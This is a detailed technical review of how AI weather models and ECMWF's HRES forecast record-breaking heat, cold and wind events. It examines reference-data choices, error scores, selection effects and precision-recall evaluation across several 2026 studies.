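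In the maps in the preprint by Zhang and colleagues, no cell has more than about 10 wind records in the ERA5 data, while the highest class in the HRES-fc0 data runs from 50 to 700. For cold records, the highest class runs from 50 to 750, an upper limit that must be rounded because there were only 732 test times in 2020. Some cells therefore appear to have counted as record-breaking for most of the year, which suggests something more lasting than a few stronger gusts.

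This pattern, which weather cannot produce, is what one would expect if the two datasets differed by a nearly constant amount in those cells. For example, air temperature falls by about 6.5 K per kilometre of height, so if the terrain in HRES is 800 metres higher than in ERA5 at some point in a tropical mountain range, HRES-fc0 will be about 5 K colder there all year. Where temperatures vary little from day to day, that difference may be enough to put ordinary nights below the coldest value in ERA5.

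HRES-fc0 has about 285,000 more wind records than ERA5, and 570 such cells with 500 extra records each, less than a quarter of one percent of the land cells, would account for the whole difference. The maps don't show how much of the increase comes from cells like these, but the possibility is a reason to treat the wind count with caution. A model that has learned the usual difference between the two datasets at such a cell could forecast many of the "records" there without forecasting any unusual weather. This may help the operational version of GraphCast, which its developers fine-tuned on HRES-fc0 data. Operational Pangu-Weather had no such fine-tuning.

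The two datasets also differ in how intense the records were. HRES-fc0 shows slightly weaker heat and cold than ERA5 for events on the ERA5 list, but stronger extremes for events on the HRES-fc0 list. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a selection effect may explain the first result, and the second result supports this. Each list over-represents events for which its own dataset is too extreme, so the other dataset tends to look milder. For example, suppose the true temperature is 40.8 °C and the old record is 41.0 °C. If ERA5 gives 41.3 °C and HRES-fc0 gives 40.6 °C, the event appears only on the ERA5 list.

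### How many records the two datasets share

Two datasets can give similar totals but disagree on many of the individual records. Wessel and colleagues compared the heat records of 2022 in ERA5 and HRES-fc0, again using ERA5 values from 1979–2017 as the old records. They found 622,799 records in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0. Only 317,268 were records in both, about half of the ERA5 records and 40 percent of the HRES-fc0 records.

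The two datasets agree better on milder heat. At the 90th percentile, 65 percent of the ERA5 cases also passed the threshold in HRES-fc0, and 75 percent of the HRES-fc0 cases passed it in ERA5. These shares imply that ERA5 had about 15 percent more cases at this level, whereas HRES-fc0 had 28 percent more records. HRES-fc0 thus has relatively more values at the very top of the range, a pattern that a uniform temperature difference between the datasets would not produce.

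Many of the records that don't match fall on similar days and in nearby cells. The datasets often show the same heatwave but place the record in different cells. A score that compares forecasts cell by cell still counts a record in a neighboring cell as a miss.

HRES-fc0 has many more cases of extreme heat than ERA5 over mountains and along coasts, and more over Central Asia. It is cooler than ERA5 on average across much of the tropics and South and East Asia, and warmer in parts of the Arctic and the northern mid-latitudes. Wessel and colleagues attribute the differences over mountains to resolution. They appear to swap the two resolutions in their main text, giving 9 kilometres for ERA5 and 31 for HRES-fc0, but give them correctly in their appendix.

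They consider HRES-fc0 more reliable than ERA5 because it comes from a newer version of ECMWF's model, uses more observations and has a finer grid. These are good reasons to use it to judge the temperature on a given day, but weaker reasons to use it to decide whether that day broke a record, since the old record still comes from ERA5. A consistent test would need a 1979–2017 baseline from the same system, but HRES has only run on its 9-kilometre grid since 2016. The choice of reference data affected the counts and also changed how some of the AI ensembles ranked against ECMWF's.

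The totals for 2022 are several times those for 2020, but the records were counted differently, so the totals don't show that 2022 had more record heat. Wessel and colleagues set a separate old record for each hour of the day, so a midnight value is compared only with earlier midnight values. In a 31-day month, that means 1,209 values instead of 4,836, which makes a chance record four times as likely. They also used 351,848 land cells, which suggests they kept Antarctica. With two test times a day, these choices raise the number of records expected by chance nearly sixfold, from about 37,700 to about 216,000, while the ERA5 count for 2022 is less than four times the one for 2020.

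## Forecast errors on the observed records

Zhang and colleagues judged the models mainly by how far their forecasts were from the observed values of the record-breaking events. They calculated one RMSE for each combination of record type, model and lead time, using only forecasts whose target cell and time belong to the record set.

### How the score works

For heat records two days ahead, the calculation has four steps:

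1. For every heat record, find the model's forecast for that cell and time that started two days earlier.
2. Subtract the observed temperature from the forecast temperature and square the difference.
3. Multiply the result by a weight for the area of the cell.
4. Add up the weighted squares, divide by the sum of the weights and take the square root.

In symbols, this is

RMSE(τ) = √( Σ w(s) [f(s, t, τ) − y(s, t)]² / Σ w(s) ).

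Both sums run over all the record-breaking events (s, t). The forecast for cell s at time t with lead time τ is f(s, t, τ), the observed value is y(s, t), and w(s) is the weight of the cell. The weight is proportional to the cosine of the latitude, so a cell at 60 degrees north counts half as much as one at the equator. The forecast bias uses the same sums without squaring the errors:

bias(τ) = Σ w(s) [f(s, t, τ) − y(s, t)] / Σ w(s).

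A model has a negative bias if it underestimates heat or wind records, and a positive bias if it underestimates the intensity of cold records, because its forecasts are then too warm.

Here is an invented example with three heat records:

| Cell | Latitude | Weight | Observed | Forecast | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 1.0 | 36.0 °C | 35.0 °C | −1.0 K | 1.0 |
| B | 60°N | 0.5 | 31.0 °C | 28.0 °C | −3.0 K | 9.0 |
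| C | 60°N | 0.5 | 30.0 °C | 31.0 °C | +1.0 K | 1.0 |

The weighted squares add up to 1.0 + 4.5 + 0.5 = 6.0 and the weights to 2.0, so the mean squared error is 3.0 and the RMSE is √3.0, or about 1.7 K. The bias is (−1.0 − 1.5 + 0.5)/2.0 = −1.0 K. Cell B accounts for three quarters of the squared error despite its small weight, because squaring makes large misses count much more than small ones.

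The mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance of the errors. In the example, 3.0 = 1.0 + 2.0, so a third of the squared error comes from forecasting too low on average and the rest from scatter. A forecaster could not fix this bias by adding 1 K to every forecast, because forecasts for ordinary days would then be too warm. The correction would work only if the forecaster already knew which days would break a record.

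### Results for 2020

Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, but Pangu-Weather did not. All three AI models had smaller wind errors than HRES at nearly all lead times. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the smallest errors at almost every lead time.

Zhang and colleagues show these errors only as curves. The values below are approximate readings from the figures in their paper, its preprint and a talk they gave in May 2026. They cover all four models, from the best model's error at 12 hours to the worst model's error at about ten days.

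| Data | Smallest RMSE | Largest RMSE | Largest bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| All temperatures | 1 K | 4 K | −0.3 K |
| Heat records | 1 K | 8 K | −6 K |
| Cold records | 1–2 K | 10 K | +8 K |
| All wind speeds | 0.6 m/s | 1.8 m/s | −0.8 m/s |
| Wind records | 1 m/s | 7 m/s | −6 m/s |

Any model would probably have larger errors on records than on ordinary days, because records are far from normal and forecasts become less certain with lead time. The evidence against AI models in particular is therefore that the order of the models changes on records, not that the errors in the table are large.

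HRES's advantage over the AI models is largest at short lead times and shrinks after about five days. Both HRES and the AI models forecast records less accurately as lead time increases.

The AI models' forecasts are generally too cool on heat records and too warm on cold records. Over all weather, their biases are small and mixed. GraphCast, for example, is slightly too cool, while FuXi is too warm beyond seven days. A map of GraphCast's two-day forecasts shows that they underestimate record heat in the tropics, the mid-latitudes and the far north, although heatwaves have different causes in these regions. The corresponding map for HRES shows a more even mix of forecasts that are too high and too low.

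### Errors on larger records

The study also recalculates the errors for events that beat the old record by at least a given margin, starting from zero, which includes all the records. For all three AI models and all record types, the RMSE rises almost linearly as the margin grows.

Some of the records beat the old value by at least 6 K or 6 m/s. For these, the largest AI errors two days ahead are roughly as follows, again read from the scales of the figures:

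| Type of record | Largest RMSE | Largest bias |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 5 K | −5 K |
| Cold | 10 K | +10 K |
| Wind | 14 m/s | −12 m/s |

The bias is nearly as large as the RMSE in each row, so scatter adds little to these errors. Zhang et al. (2026) likewise conclude that bias is the main source of the AI models' errors on records.

HRES is much less sensitive to the margin. The preprint by Zhang and colleagues describes the HRES error as nearly constant for heat and cold records, with a mild underestimate for wind. The published version still describes the error as nearly constant for cold, but reports a mild underestimate for both heat and wind. In both versions, HRES underestimates records by far less than the AI models do.

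(The preprint's supplementary plots of bias against exceedance are unreliable. One of them has a scale for wind bias that goes beyond −100 m/s, although the RMSE of the same forecasts is only around 10 m/s. A bias can never be larger than the RMSE, so the plots probably contain a scaling error. The scales in the later talk are consistent with this rule.)

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI models behave as if their forecasts at each place had an "implicit (soft) cap" near the most extreme value in the training data. They regard this as a failure to extrapolate.

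If the AI models could not forecast values beyond the old record, every error would be at least as large as the margin by which the record was broken. Heat records broken by 6 K or more would then have an RMSE of at least 6 K. The largest AI error for such records is only about 3 K at a lead time of 12 hours in the preprint and about 5 K at two days in the talk, so the models must have forecast temperatures above the old record in many of these cases. For cold and wind, the largest two-day errors are well above 6, so at least one of the models may often have forecast values that did not reach the old record.

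The straight-line growth could also have another cause. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that even an ideal forecast of the mean underestimates events that someone has picked out afterwards for being extreme. The underestimate can grow as the selection becomes stricter. If forecasts and temperatures follow bell curves, the average error of such a forecast on days that turn out to have temperature x is

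E[f − X | X = x] = −(1 − ρ²)(x − μ),

where μ is the normal temperature and ρ is the correlation between the forecast and the outcome. This is also a straight line, and it has no bend or cap at the old record.

The slope, 1 − ρ², equals the forecast's mean squared error divided by the variance of the temperature. Suppose the RMSE two days ahead is 1.5 K and temperatures vary around normal with a standard deviation of 4 K. The slope is then 2.25/16, or about 0.14, so an extra 6 K of exceedance would add only about 0.8 K to the underestimate. The figures show an increase of several kelvin for at least one AI model.

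By this rough estimate, the selection effect explains only part of the growth. It could explain more if the largest exceedances come mostly from places and situations where the weather is hard to predict, since the slope is steeper there. Van Velthoven and colleagues also note that their derivation needs qualifications when a curve combines different forecast situations. Growing bias alone is therefore weak evidence of a cap. A better test would plot the errors for temperatures on both sides of the old record and look for a bend at the record. The published curves cannot show such a bend because they begin at the record.

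The selection effect also doesn't explain why HRES does better. When the afternoon that is equally likely to reach 30 or 40 degrees does reach 40, a forecast of the mean, 35, is 5 degrees too low. In the same cases, a perfect physical model that produces a single run would forecast 30 half of the time and 40 the other half, so its errors would be −10 and 0, which also average −5.

| Forecast | Bias when 40 °C occurs | RMSE when 40 °C occurs |
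|---|---|---|
| The mean, 35 °C | −5 K | 5.0 K |
| A perfect single run, 30 or 40 °C | −5 K | 7.1 K |

The two forecasts have the same bias, but the single run has a larger RMSE. In general, a perfect single run has the same average as an ideal mean forecast made from the same information, but with added scatter. Producing one physically possible course of the weather should therefore not, by itself, give HRES an advantage on records.

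HRES's smaller errors must have some other cause. It may have better information about these events, or it may forecast extremes too often, which a score limited to observed records does not penalise. It may also benefit from the data used to check it. The added scatter of a single run grows with lead time, which may be why HRES's advantage shrinks after five days.

### Checks on the ranking

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison for each season and for several climate zones, and HRES was still generally better on records. In the preprint, the largest errors on heat records are around 10 K in December to February and around 7 K in June to August. They are around 4 K in the tropics and 8 K in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. Temperatures vary less from day to day in the tropics and in summer, so large errors are less likely.

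Errors are even larger in the southern hemisphere outside the tropics, up to about 12 K for heat. In the preprint, Zhang et al. label this region as 20 to 90 degrees south, which would include Antarctica. If that label is correct, these values include the strange behaviour over Antarctica that led them to exclude it elsewhere.

The ranking was the same in the 2018 test, which did not include FuXi. The version of GraphCast used for 2018 was trained only on data up to 2017, so the extra training data in the 2020 version do not explain the result. The matching rankings also make it less likely that one unusual heatwave or storm decided the outcome.

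HRES also remained more accurate than the AI models with records at 06 and 18 UTC, with the 31-day running window, and with only the largest exceedance per cell and month. These checks mostly change which events count. They keep the same scoring method, so they could not reveal a problem with scoring only observed records or with the reference data.

Only the test of the operational models uses different reference data. It takes the longer list of records from HRES-fc0 and compares HRES, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather forecasts with that same dataset. HRES again had the smallest errors on heat, cold and wind records, and the AI models' errors again grew with the margin by which the record was broken.

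The largest errors on cold records were about 6 K in this test, compared with 10 K in the main one. On wind records, they were about 5 m/s, compared with 7 m/s. The two tests cover different models, so the values aren't strictly comparable. Still, one would expect smaller errors if many of the extra records come from a constant difference between the datasets in some cells, because such a record can occur in ordinary weather.

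### The confidence bands

The study's figures show a 95 percent confidence band around each curve. To calculate it, the authors assume that the average squared error follows a bell curve, as it would for a large number of independent events. If μ is the true mean squared error, σ the standard deviation of the squared errors and N the number of events, the interval for the RMSE should be

√μ ± 1.96 σ/√(4μN).

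In both the preprint and the published paper, the formula for the RMSE interval has μ at its centre instead of √μ. For an RMSE of 2 K, it would give an interval centred on 4 instead of 2. This is probably a misprint and not a mistake in the calculations, because the expression for the width is correct and Zhang et al. obtained similar intervals with a second method.

The assumption of independence is a more serious problem, because a forecast that misses a heatwave is wrong in thousands of neighbouring cells at once. If the forecast errors follow a bell curve around zero, the formula simplifies to RMSE × (1 ± 1.96/√(2N)). With all 162,751 heat records treated as independent, the margin is about 0.3 percent, or 0.007 K for an RMSE of 2 K. If they amounted to only 200 independent cases, the margin would be about 10 percent, or 0.2 K.

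The second method, a bootstrap, draws 1,000 random samples from the existing data and measures how much the result varies. It probably does not solve the problem, because drawing individual events also treats neighbouring cells as independent. This may be why the two methods agreed. Drawing whole weeks or whole weather systems would give a more realistic uncertainty band.

Biegert and colleagues make the same simplification in their study of 2022 and warn that allowing for dependence would probably widen their intervals. They add that forecast errors are less strongly linked between neighbouring places than the weather itself is, because a good forecast already accounts for much of the weather those places share.

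The ranking could be reliable even if the bands were wider. All the models forecast the same events and tend to make large errors on the same ones, so the difference between two models can be more certain than the error of either. The right test would measure how much this difference varies across independent weather events. Until someone does this, the agreement between 2018 and 2020 is better evidence for the ranking than the narrow bands.

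### Different reference data for HRES and the AI models

The main test uses events from ERA5 for all the models, but it compares the AI forecasts with ERA5 and the HRES forecasts with HRES-fc0.

This combination can favour HRES, because a list of ERA5 records over-represents cases in which ERA5 happens to be too extreme. The AI models are evaluated against these values, while HRES is evaluated against a dataset that was not used to select the records.

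In the earlier invented example, ERA5 gives 41.3 °C, HRES-fc0 gives 40.6 °C and the old record is 41.0 °C. If HRES and an AI model both forecast 40.7 °C, the AI model has an error of −0.6 K against ERA5, while HRES has an error of +0.1 K against HRES-fc0. The event is in the set because the ERA5 value is above the record. If the ERA5 and HRES-fc0 values were swapped, the event would be excluded, so the set has no opposite case to offset this difference in errors.

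To estimate how large this effect could be, suppose ERA5 temperatures vary around normal with a standard deviation of 4 K, and random errors in ERA5 have a standard deviation of 1 K. Errors then make up a sixteenth of the variance, so a value 12 K above normal is on average 0.75 K too high. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 K, the value is on average about 0.2 K too high. An effect of this size could matter at a lead time of 12 hours, when the best models have an RMSE of around 1 K, but it is too small to produce the AI models' largest errors.

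HRES still wins in the operational test, where all the models are scored against the same values, so unequal reference data cannot be the only reason for its advantage. But those values come from HRES-fc0, which has the same terrain, grid and model physics as HRES, and this biases the test in favour of HRES. If HRES is always colder than ERA5 on some mountain, HRES-fc0 is colder there too, so the difference doesn't count as an error for HRES. Pangu-Weather was trained only on ERA5 and may drift back towards ERA5's typical values during a forecast.

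The operational GraphCast had an advantage over HRES because its fine-tuning data, HRES-fc0 from 2016 to 2021, included the test year 2020. It still had larger errors than HRES on the records.

Biegert and colleagues avoided this overlap by testing operational models on 2022, a year that none of them had been trained on. They compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a newer AI model, Aurora, using the ECMWF analyses as the reference for all four. On observed heat, cold and wind records, HRES generally had the lowest squared error at lead times from one to ten days, and Pangu-Weather generally had the highest. This confirms the operational result in another year and extends it to a newer model, but Biegert and colleagues acknowledge that their reference data arguably give HRES a slight advantage.

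Van Velthoven and colleagues included the missing case, a test with ERA5 as the reference for every model, in their new analysis of the 2020 forecasts. They kept the forecasts and events fixed and changed only the data used to calculate the errors. At a lead time of two days, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi all had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records when ERA5 was the reference, but HRES had the smallest errors when HRES-fc0 was the reference.

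| Test | Source of the events | Reference for AI models | Reference for HRES | Smaller error on heat and cold records | Smaller error on wind records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, main test, 2020 | ERA5 | ERA5 | HRES-fc0 | HRES | HRES |
| Zhang and colleagues, operational models, 2020 | HRES-fc0 | HRES-fc0 | HRES-fc0 | HRES | HRES |
| Biegert and colleagues, operational models, 2022 | ECMWF analyses | ECMWF analyses | ECMWF analyses | HRES | HRES |
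| Van Velthoven and colleagues, 2020 | ERA5 | ERA5 | ERA5 | AI models | HRES |
| Van Velthoven and colleagues, 2020 | ERA5 | HRES-fc0 | HRES-fc0 | HRES | HRES |

The reversal for temperature also appears in the errors over all weather, so it is not specific to records. Van Velthoven and colleagues found the same reversal for heat when they kept only the records that both HRES and an AI model had correctly forecast, which shows that it does not depend on cases that one model missed. The simplest explanation is that each model does best against the dataset it resembles. Differences between the datasets increase the measured errors of HRES when it is tested against ERA5, and of the standard AI models when they are tested against HRES-fc0.

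Their test also differs from the original in taking the old records from 1979–2019 and using a 1.5-degree grid, which smooths out local peaks. The reversal therefore doesn't prove that the original temperature ranking is wrong at 0.25 degrees, but it does show that which model performs better on temperature records can depend on the reference data.

The result for wind is firmer because HRES had smaller errors than the AI models on observed wind records at every lead time and with every combination of reference data that Van Velthoven and colleagues tested. However, the AI models did better than HRES against ERA5 on wind records that both had forecast, so the advantage of HRES on wind depends on choosing events by what occurred.

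One way to reduce the selection problem for temperature would be to keep only events that are records in both ERA5 and HRES-fc0, and again check each model against its own dataset. No model would then have the advantage of being checked against a dataset that wasn't used to select the events, but fewer events would remain. Weather stations offer a more independent check, although both datasets already draw on station measurements. Zhang and colleagues suggested such a check for future work, and Wessel and colleagues have since made one for ensemble forecasts.

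## Forecasts of whether a record would be broken

A forecast can be close to the observed temperature and still be wrong about a record. If the old record is 41.0 °C, a forecast of 40.9 °C on a day that reaches 41.1 °C is only 0.2 K too low but fails to predict the record. A forecast of 41.1 °C on a day that reaches 45 °C correctly predicts a record but is almost 4 K too low. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested whether the models forecast records at the right places and times, whatever the size of the error.

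Zhang et al. compared every forecast and every observed value with the old record for its cell and month to determine whether it broke the record. This test uses all land cells and times, so it also counts records that a model predicted but that did not occur. The observed values again come from ERA5 for the standard AI models and from HRES-fc0 for HRES.

### Precision and recall

There are four possible outcomes for each forecast. This table shows invented counts for 100,000 forecasts:

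| | Record occurred | No record occurred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record forecast | 48 hits | 32 false alarms | 80 |
| No record forecast | 52 misses | 99,868 correct rejections | 99,920 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of forecast records that occurred, here 48 of 80, or 60 percent. Recall is the share of actual records that the model had forecast, here 48 of 100, or 48 percent.

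Neither measure uses the correct rejections, the cases where no record was forecast and none occurred. Including them would hide the errors, because a model that never forecasts a record would be right 99.9 percent of the time, the same as the forecasts in the table.

Unlike the study's error scores, its formulas for precision and recall do not weight cells by area, so the far north has more influence on these results.

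### From a single forecast to a curve

Some users would accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer records. A precision-recall curve shows this trade-off by plotting precision against recall as the bar for forecasting a record moves up or down. With an ensemble, the bar can be a probability. A deterministic forecast gives only one point, so Zhang and colleagues make its values more or less extreme to get the others:

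scaled forecast = forecast + gain × σ. (5)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the forecasts, which Zhang et al. estimate separately for each model, cell, month and lead time from the 2020 data. The gain ranges from −1.5 to 1.5 and is the same for all cells. A gain of 0 leaves the forecast unchanged. If σ is 2 K, a gain of 1 raises a forecast of 40 °C to 42 °C, enough to break a record of 41 °C.

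The model in the invented example might give these three points:

| Gain | Hits | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25 | 5 | 83% | 25% |
| 0 | 48 | 32 | 60% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 70 | 105 | 40% | 70% |

One model's curve is better than another's if its precision is higher at every level of recall. The curve penalizes a model only lightly for forecasts that are always too mild, because a positive gain offsets this bias. It mainly measures whether the model's highest forecasts, relative to the old records, fall on the days when records occur.

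Lam and colleagues introduced the gain in their tests of GraphCast, but they multiplied each forecast's distance from the median climate:

scaled forecast = median + gain × (forecast − median).

With a median of 30 °C, a gain of 1.2 also changes a forecast of 40 °C to 42 °C. In this version, a gain of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged.

For a single cell with a fixed median and σ, the two methods produce the same curve, since both shift the temperature at which a forecast counts as a record. They differ when results from many cells are combined into one curve. Equation 5 shifts that temperature by the same number of standard deviations in every cell, while in GraphCast's method the shift depends on how far the record is from the median.

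Zhang and colleagues call their version "theoretically more justified". If the uncertainty of every forecast follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a gain of 1 gives the 84th percentile of that curve in every cell. The scaled forecast then exceeds the old record wherever the chance of a new record is above 16 percent. Using the same gain everywhere therefore applies the same probability threshold in Siberia as in Africa.

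That argument requires σ to be the uncertainty of an individual forecast, but the study appears to use the variation among a model's forecasts within a month instead. For forecasts of the mean, uncertainty grows with lead time while this variation shrinks, because the forecasts stay closer to normal. The estimate of σ also uses only about 60 forecasts per cell and month. If these include both midnight and noon UTC, the difference between day and night inflates σ. In the Californian example, where afternoons are about 17 K warmer than early mornings, a gain of 0.5 would then raise every forecast by more than 4 K.

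### Combining curves from different places

*Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (Pic, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a combined curve can misrepresent the ranking in individual places. ROC curves are a related plot of the hit rate against the false alarm rate. Two of the paper's four authors, Zhang and Engelke, also worked on the record study.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Two cells have 100 records each, and both models use one common gain:

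| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Combined precision | Combined recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 hits, 0 false alarms | 90 hits, 210 false alarms | 32% | 50% |
| Model B | 50 hits, 50 false alarms | 50 hits, 50 false alarms | 50% | 50% |

Suppose model A could have scored 50 hits with only 40 false alarms in each cell, given a different gain for each. Model A is then better at this level of recall in both cells, but model B does better in the combined result because using the same gain in both cells sets A's threshold too high in one and too low in the other.

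Pic and colleagues found a real case in which HRES, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather ranked the same at two grid points, one in Shetland and one in East Greenland, but their combined curves crossed. This happened with both GraphCast's method of combining curves and the record study's. The events were values above the 75th percentile, which are far more common than records, so the case does not show that the study's record curves are wrong. But it does mean that a better global curve is weaker evidence than it looks. Pic and colleagues propose two ways of combining curves that preserve any ranking shared by all the places.

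### Record counts

The AI models forecast fewer heat, cold and wind records than ERA5 contains. HRES forecasts about as many records as HRES-fc0 contains, but slightly too many heat records at short lead times. Biegert and colleagues found that AI models also forecast too few records in 2022.

Pangu-Weather's counts zigzag as the lead time increases because forecasts for whole days use only its 24-hour network, while forecasts for other lead times also need 6-hour steps. The number of records it forecasts therefore depends partly on how the developers assembled the forecast.

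Even an ideal forecast of the mean would predict too few records, because it varies less than the weather does. In the earlier example, temperatures have a standard deviation of 4 K and the forecast has an RMSE of 1.5 K, so the forecasts have a standard deviation of √(16 − 2.25), or about 3.7 K. If both follow bell curves and the weather passes a certain level once in 4,750 values, the forecasts pass it only about once in 14,000, or a third as often. A shortage of forecast records therefore does not by itself show that a model cannot go beyond its training data.

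A model can predict the right number of records and still forecast them poorly. A single run of a physical model should vary about as much as real weather, so HRES could get the count right even if it predicted every record for the wrong day. The precision-recall curves show whether the timing was right.

### Precision-recall results

HRES had a better curve than GraphCast for heat, cold and wind records at every lead time shown. It also did better than Pangu-Weather and FuXi.

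Lam and colleagues, by contrast, had found GraphCast better at five and ten days on the hottest 2 percent of values. They looked at land areas in summer and set a separate threshold for each time of day. The record study covers all seasons, uses one threshold for the whole day and combines the cells differently, so the rarity of records may not be the only reason the ranking changed. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrated the forecasts before scoring them and found GraphCast and FuXi the most informative in most settings. The ranking was largely the same at record thresholds.

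The use of two reference datasets also affects the curves, because precision depends on how common the event is. As Pic and colleagues note,

precision = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F),

where p is the share of cases with a record, H is the recall and F is the share of cases without a record in which the model forecast one. Wind records make up 0.03 percent of cases in ERA5 but 0.19 percent in HRES-fc0. Suppose two models both have a recall of 50 percent and raise a false alarm in 0.05 percent of the other cases. The one checked against ERA5 has a precision of 23 percent, and the one checked against HRES-fc0 has a precision of 65 percent.

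HRES therefore has a large built-in advantage on wind in the main test and a smaller one on cold. The heat result is less affected by this because the two datasets contain similar numbers of heat records.

### Correlations between forecast and observed records

As a further measure, Zhang and colleagues gave each forecast and each observed value a 1 if it passed the old record and a 0 if it did not, and calculated the correlation between the two series. A correlation of 1 means that the model forecast exactly the records that occurred, and 0 means no relationship. The preprint by Zhang and colleagues gives these values for forecasts two days ahead:

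| Model | Reference data | Heat | Cold | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | HRES-fc0 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| GraphCast | ERA5 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Pangu-Weather | ERA5 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| FuXi | ERA5 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| GraphCast, operational | HRES-fc0 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Pangu-Weather, operational | HRES-fc0 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Zhang et al. (2026) present the correlation as a complement to precision and recall because it includes the correct rejections. But when events are this rare, the correct rejections hardly affect the correlation, which is almost exactly √(precision × recall). In the invented table of 100,000 forecasts, both values are 0.54.

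This relationship roughly indicates what share of the records each model correctly forecast. HRES forecast about the right number of records, so its precision and recall must be nearly equal, at around 60 percent for heat. The AI models forecast too few, so their recall must be lower than their correlation. Two days ahead, GraphCast therefore correctly forecast less than 51 percent of the heat records and less than 24 percent of the wind records.

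The operational versions allow a fairer comparison, because they share their reference data with HRES. On cold records, HRES's lead over GraphCast shrinks from 0.24 to 0.08, while Pangu-Weather falls further behind. This would be expected if many cold records in HRES-fc0 come from a constant difference from ERA5, which only the fine-tuned GraphCast could have learned. HRES's lead over GraphCast barely changes for heat and wind records.

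### What the AI models have in common

In the preprint, the AI models' heat records correlate more strongly with each other (0.60 to 0.64) than with ERA5 (about 0.50 for each model).

Two models with some skill will agree to some extent even if their mistakes are unrelated. In that case, the correlation between their forecasts would be the product of their correlations with the observed records. For GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, this would be 0.51 × 0.49, or 0.25. The actual values are more than twice as high, so the models tend to miss the same records or raise the same false alarms.

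Zhang and colleagues suggest that the AI models may have learned the same biases from their shared training data. But HRES also shares errors with the AI models. Its forecasts of heat records have a correlation of 0.47 with those of operational GraphCast, whereas the correlation would be 0.31 if the two models' errors were unrelated. Both models start from the same analysis, and some weather is hard for any model to forecast.

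The excess is larger between the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather (0.49 instead of 0.20), which suggests a cause specific to AI models. The cause could be the training data or the training goal. Models trained to keep their average error small will tend to forecast milder values in the same uncertain situations. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training models with the same goal on different data.

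Zhang et al. also report that every correlation is statistically significant, with P values below 10⁻¹⁰. A P value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the two series were unrelated. They used Pearson's chi-square test, whose statistic is the squared correlation multiplied by the number of cases. With almost 180 million cases, a correlation of 0.0005 would be enough to produce such a P value.

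The test treats neighbouring cells as independent, as the study's confidence bands do, so the true P values are unknown. A relation between the series is unsurprising, because a model with no skill in forecasting the day's weather could pass the test by producing more heat records in Africa than in Australia, where they are almost impossible at the test hours. The P values also don't show whether the difference between two models, such as 0.60 and 0.52 for heat, would recur in another year.

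## What changes when false alarms are counted

The error scores for record-breaking events use only cases in which a record occurred. They leave out false alarms, so a model that forecasts extremes too often can get lower error scores than a better model.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Suppose tomorrow's temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of 36 °C and a standard deviation of 2 K, and the old record is 39 °C. The record is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the chance of breaking it is about 7 percent. A forecaster who wants the smallest average squared error should forecast 36 °C. If only record days count, the best forecast is instead the average of all temperatures above 39 °C:

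E[X | X > 39] = 36 + 2 × φ(1.5) / (1 − Φ(1.5)) ≈ 39.9 °C.

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the share of the curve below a given point.

| Forecast | RMSE on record days | RMSE on all days |
|---|---|---|
| 36.0 °C | 4.0 K | 2.0 K |
| 39.9 °C | 0.8 K | 4.4 K |

A forecaster who gives 39.9 °C in every such situation predicts a record each time, and 93 percent of those predictions are false alarms. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named this problem and showed it in a simulation. They drew 10,000 values from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A "perfect" forecast used all the available information about each value, and an "extremist" forecast added 2.5 to the perfect one. The extremist's mean squared error was about ten times as large over all the values (6.96 against 0.67), but smaller on the largest 5 percent (1.61 against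 2.12).

Much smaller exaggerations also improve the score on record days. If a forecaster adds a constant b to every forecast, the mean squared error on those days changes by b² − 2bu, where u is the average underestimate, so any addition smaller than 2u lowers the error. Because the cases are picked for their extreme outcomes, u is usually above zero even for a good forecast. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) recommends grouping the cases by forecast instead of by outcome. For example, over all days with a forecast of 36 °C, the observed temperatures should average 36 °C.

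The dilemma is weaker when the weather is easy to predict, because u is then small. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the perfect forecast also scored best on the largest values once the remaining uncertainty was low enough. Exaggeration should therefore help a model less at lead times of one or two days than at ten. HRES's lead on records is largest at short lead times, so exaggeration alone is a less convincing explanation for it.

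### The replies in the original study

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the dilemma and write that the error on observed records should not be the only criterion. They offer three other pieces of evidence.

The models have similar errors over all weather, so none of them appears to be designed to exaggerate extremes. This rules out an exaggeration as crude as the one in the simulation, but not one confined to the hottest days. If someone added 3 K to the hottest 1 percent of values in a well-calibrated forecast with an RMSE of 1.5 K, the overall RMSE would rise only to 1.53 K.

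HRES did better on the precision-recall curves, which are stronger evidence because they count false alarms. A model gains little on them by making all its forecasts more extreme. The different reference data and the combination of grid cells still limit what we can conclude from the curves.

The third reply is a test that selects cases by forecast instead of by outcome. It compares HRES with the operational version of GraphCast on the cases in which both models forecast a record:

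I(τ) = { (s, t) : f_HRES(s, t, τ) > r(s, m(t)) and f_GraphCast(s, t, τ) > r(s, m(t)) }.

Here f is a model's forecast and r is the old record. The set includes cases in which both models wrongly forecast a record. Zhang and colleagues report that the results look similar to those for observed records, with HRES ahead, but that the set is much smaller.

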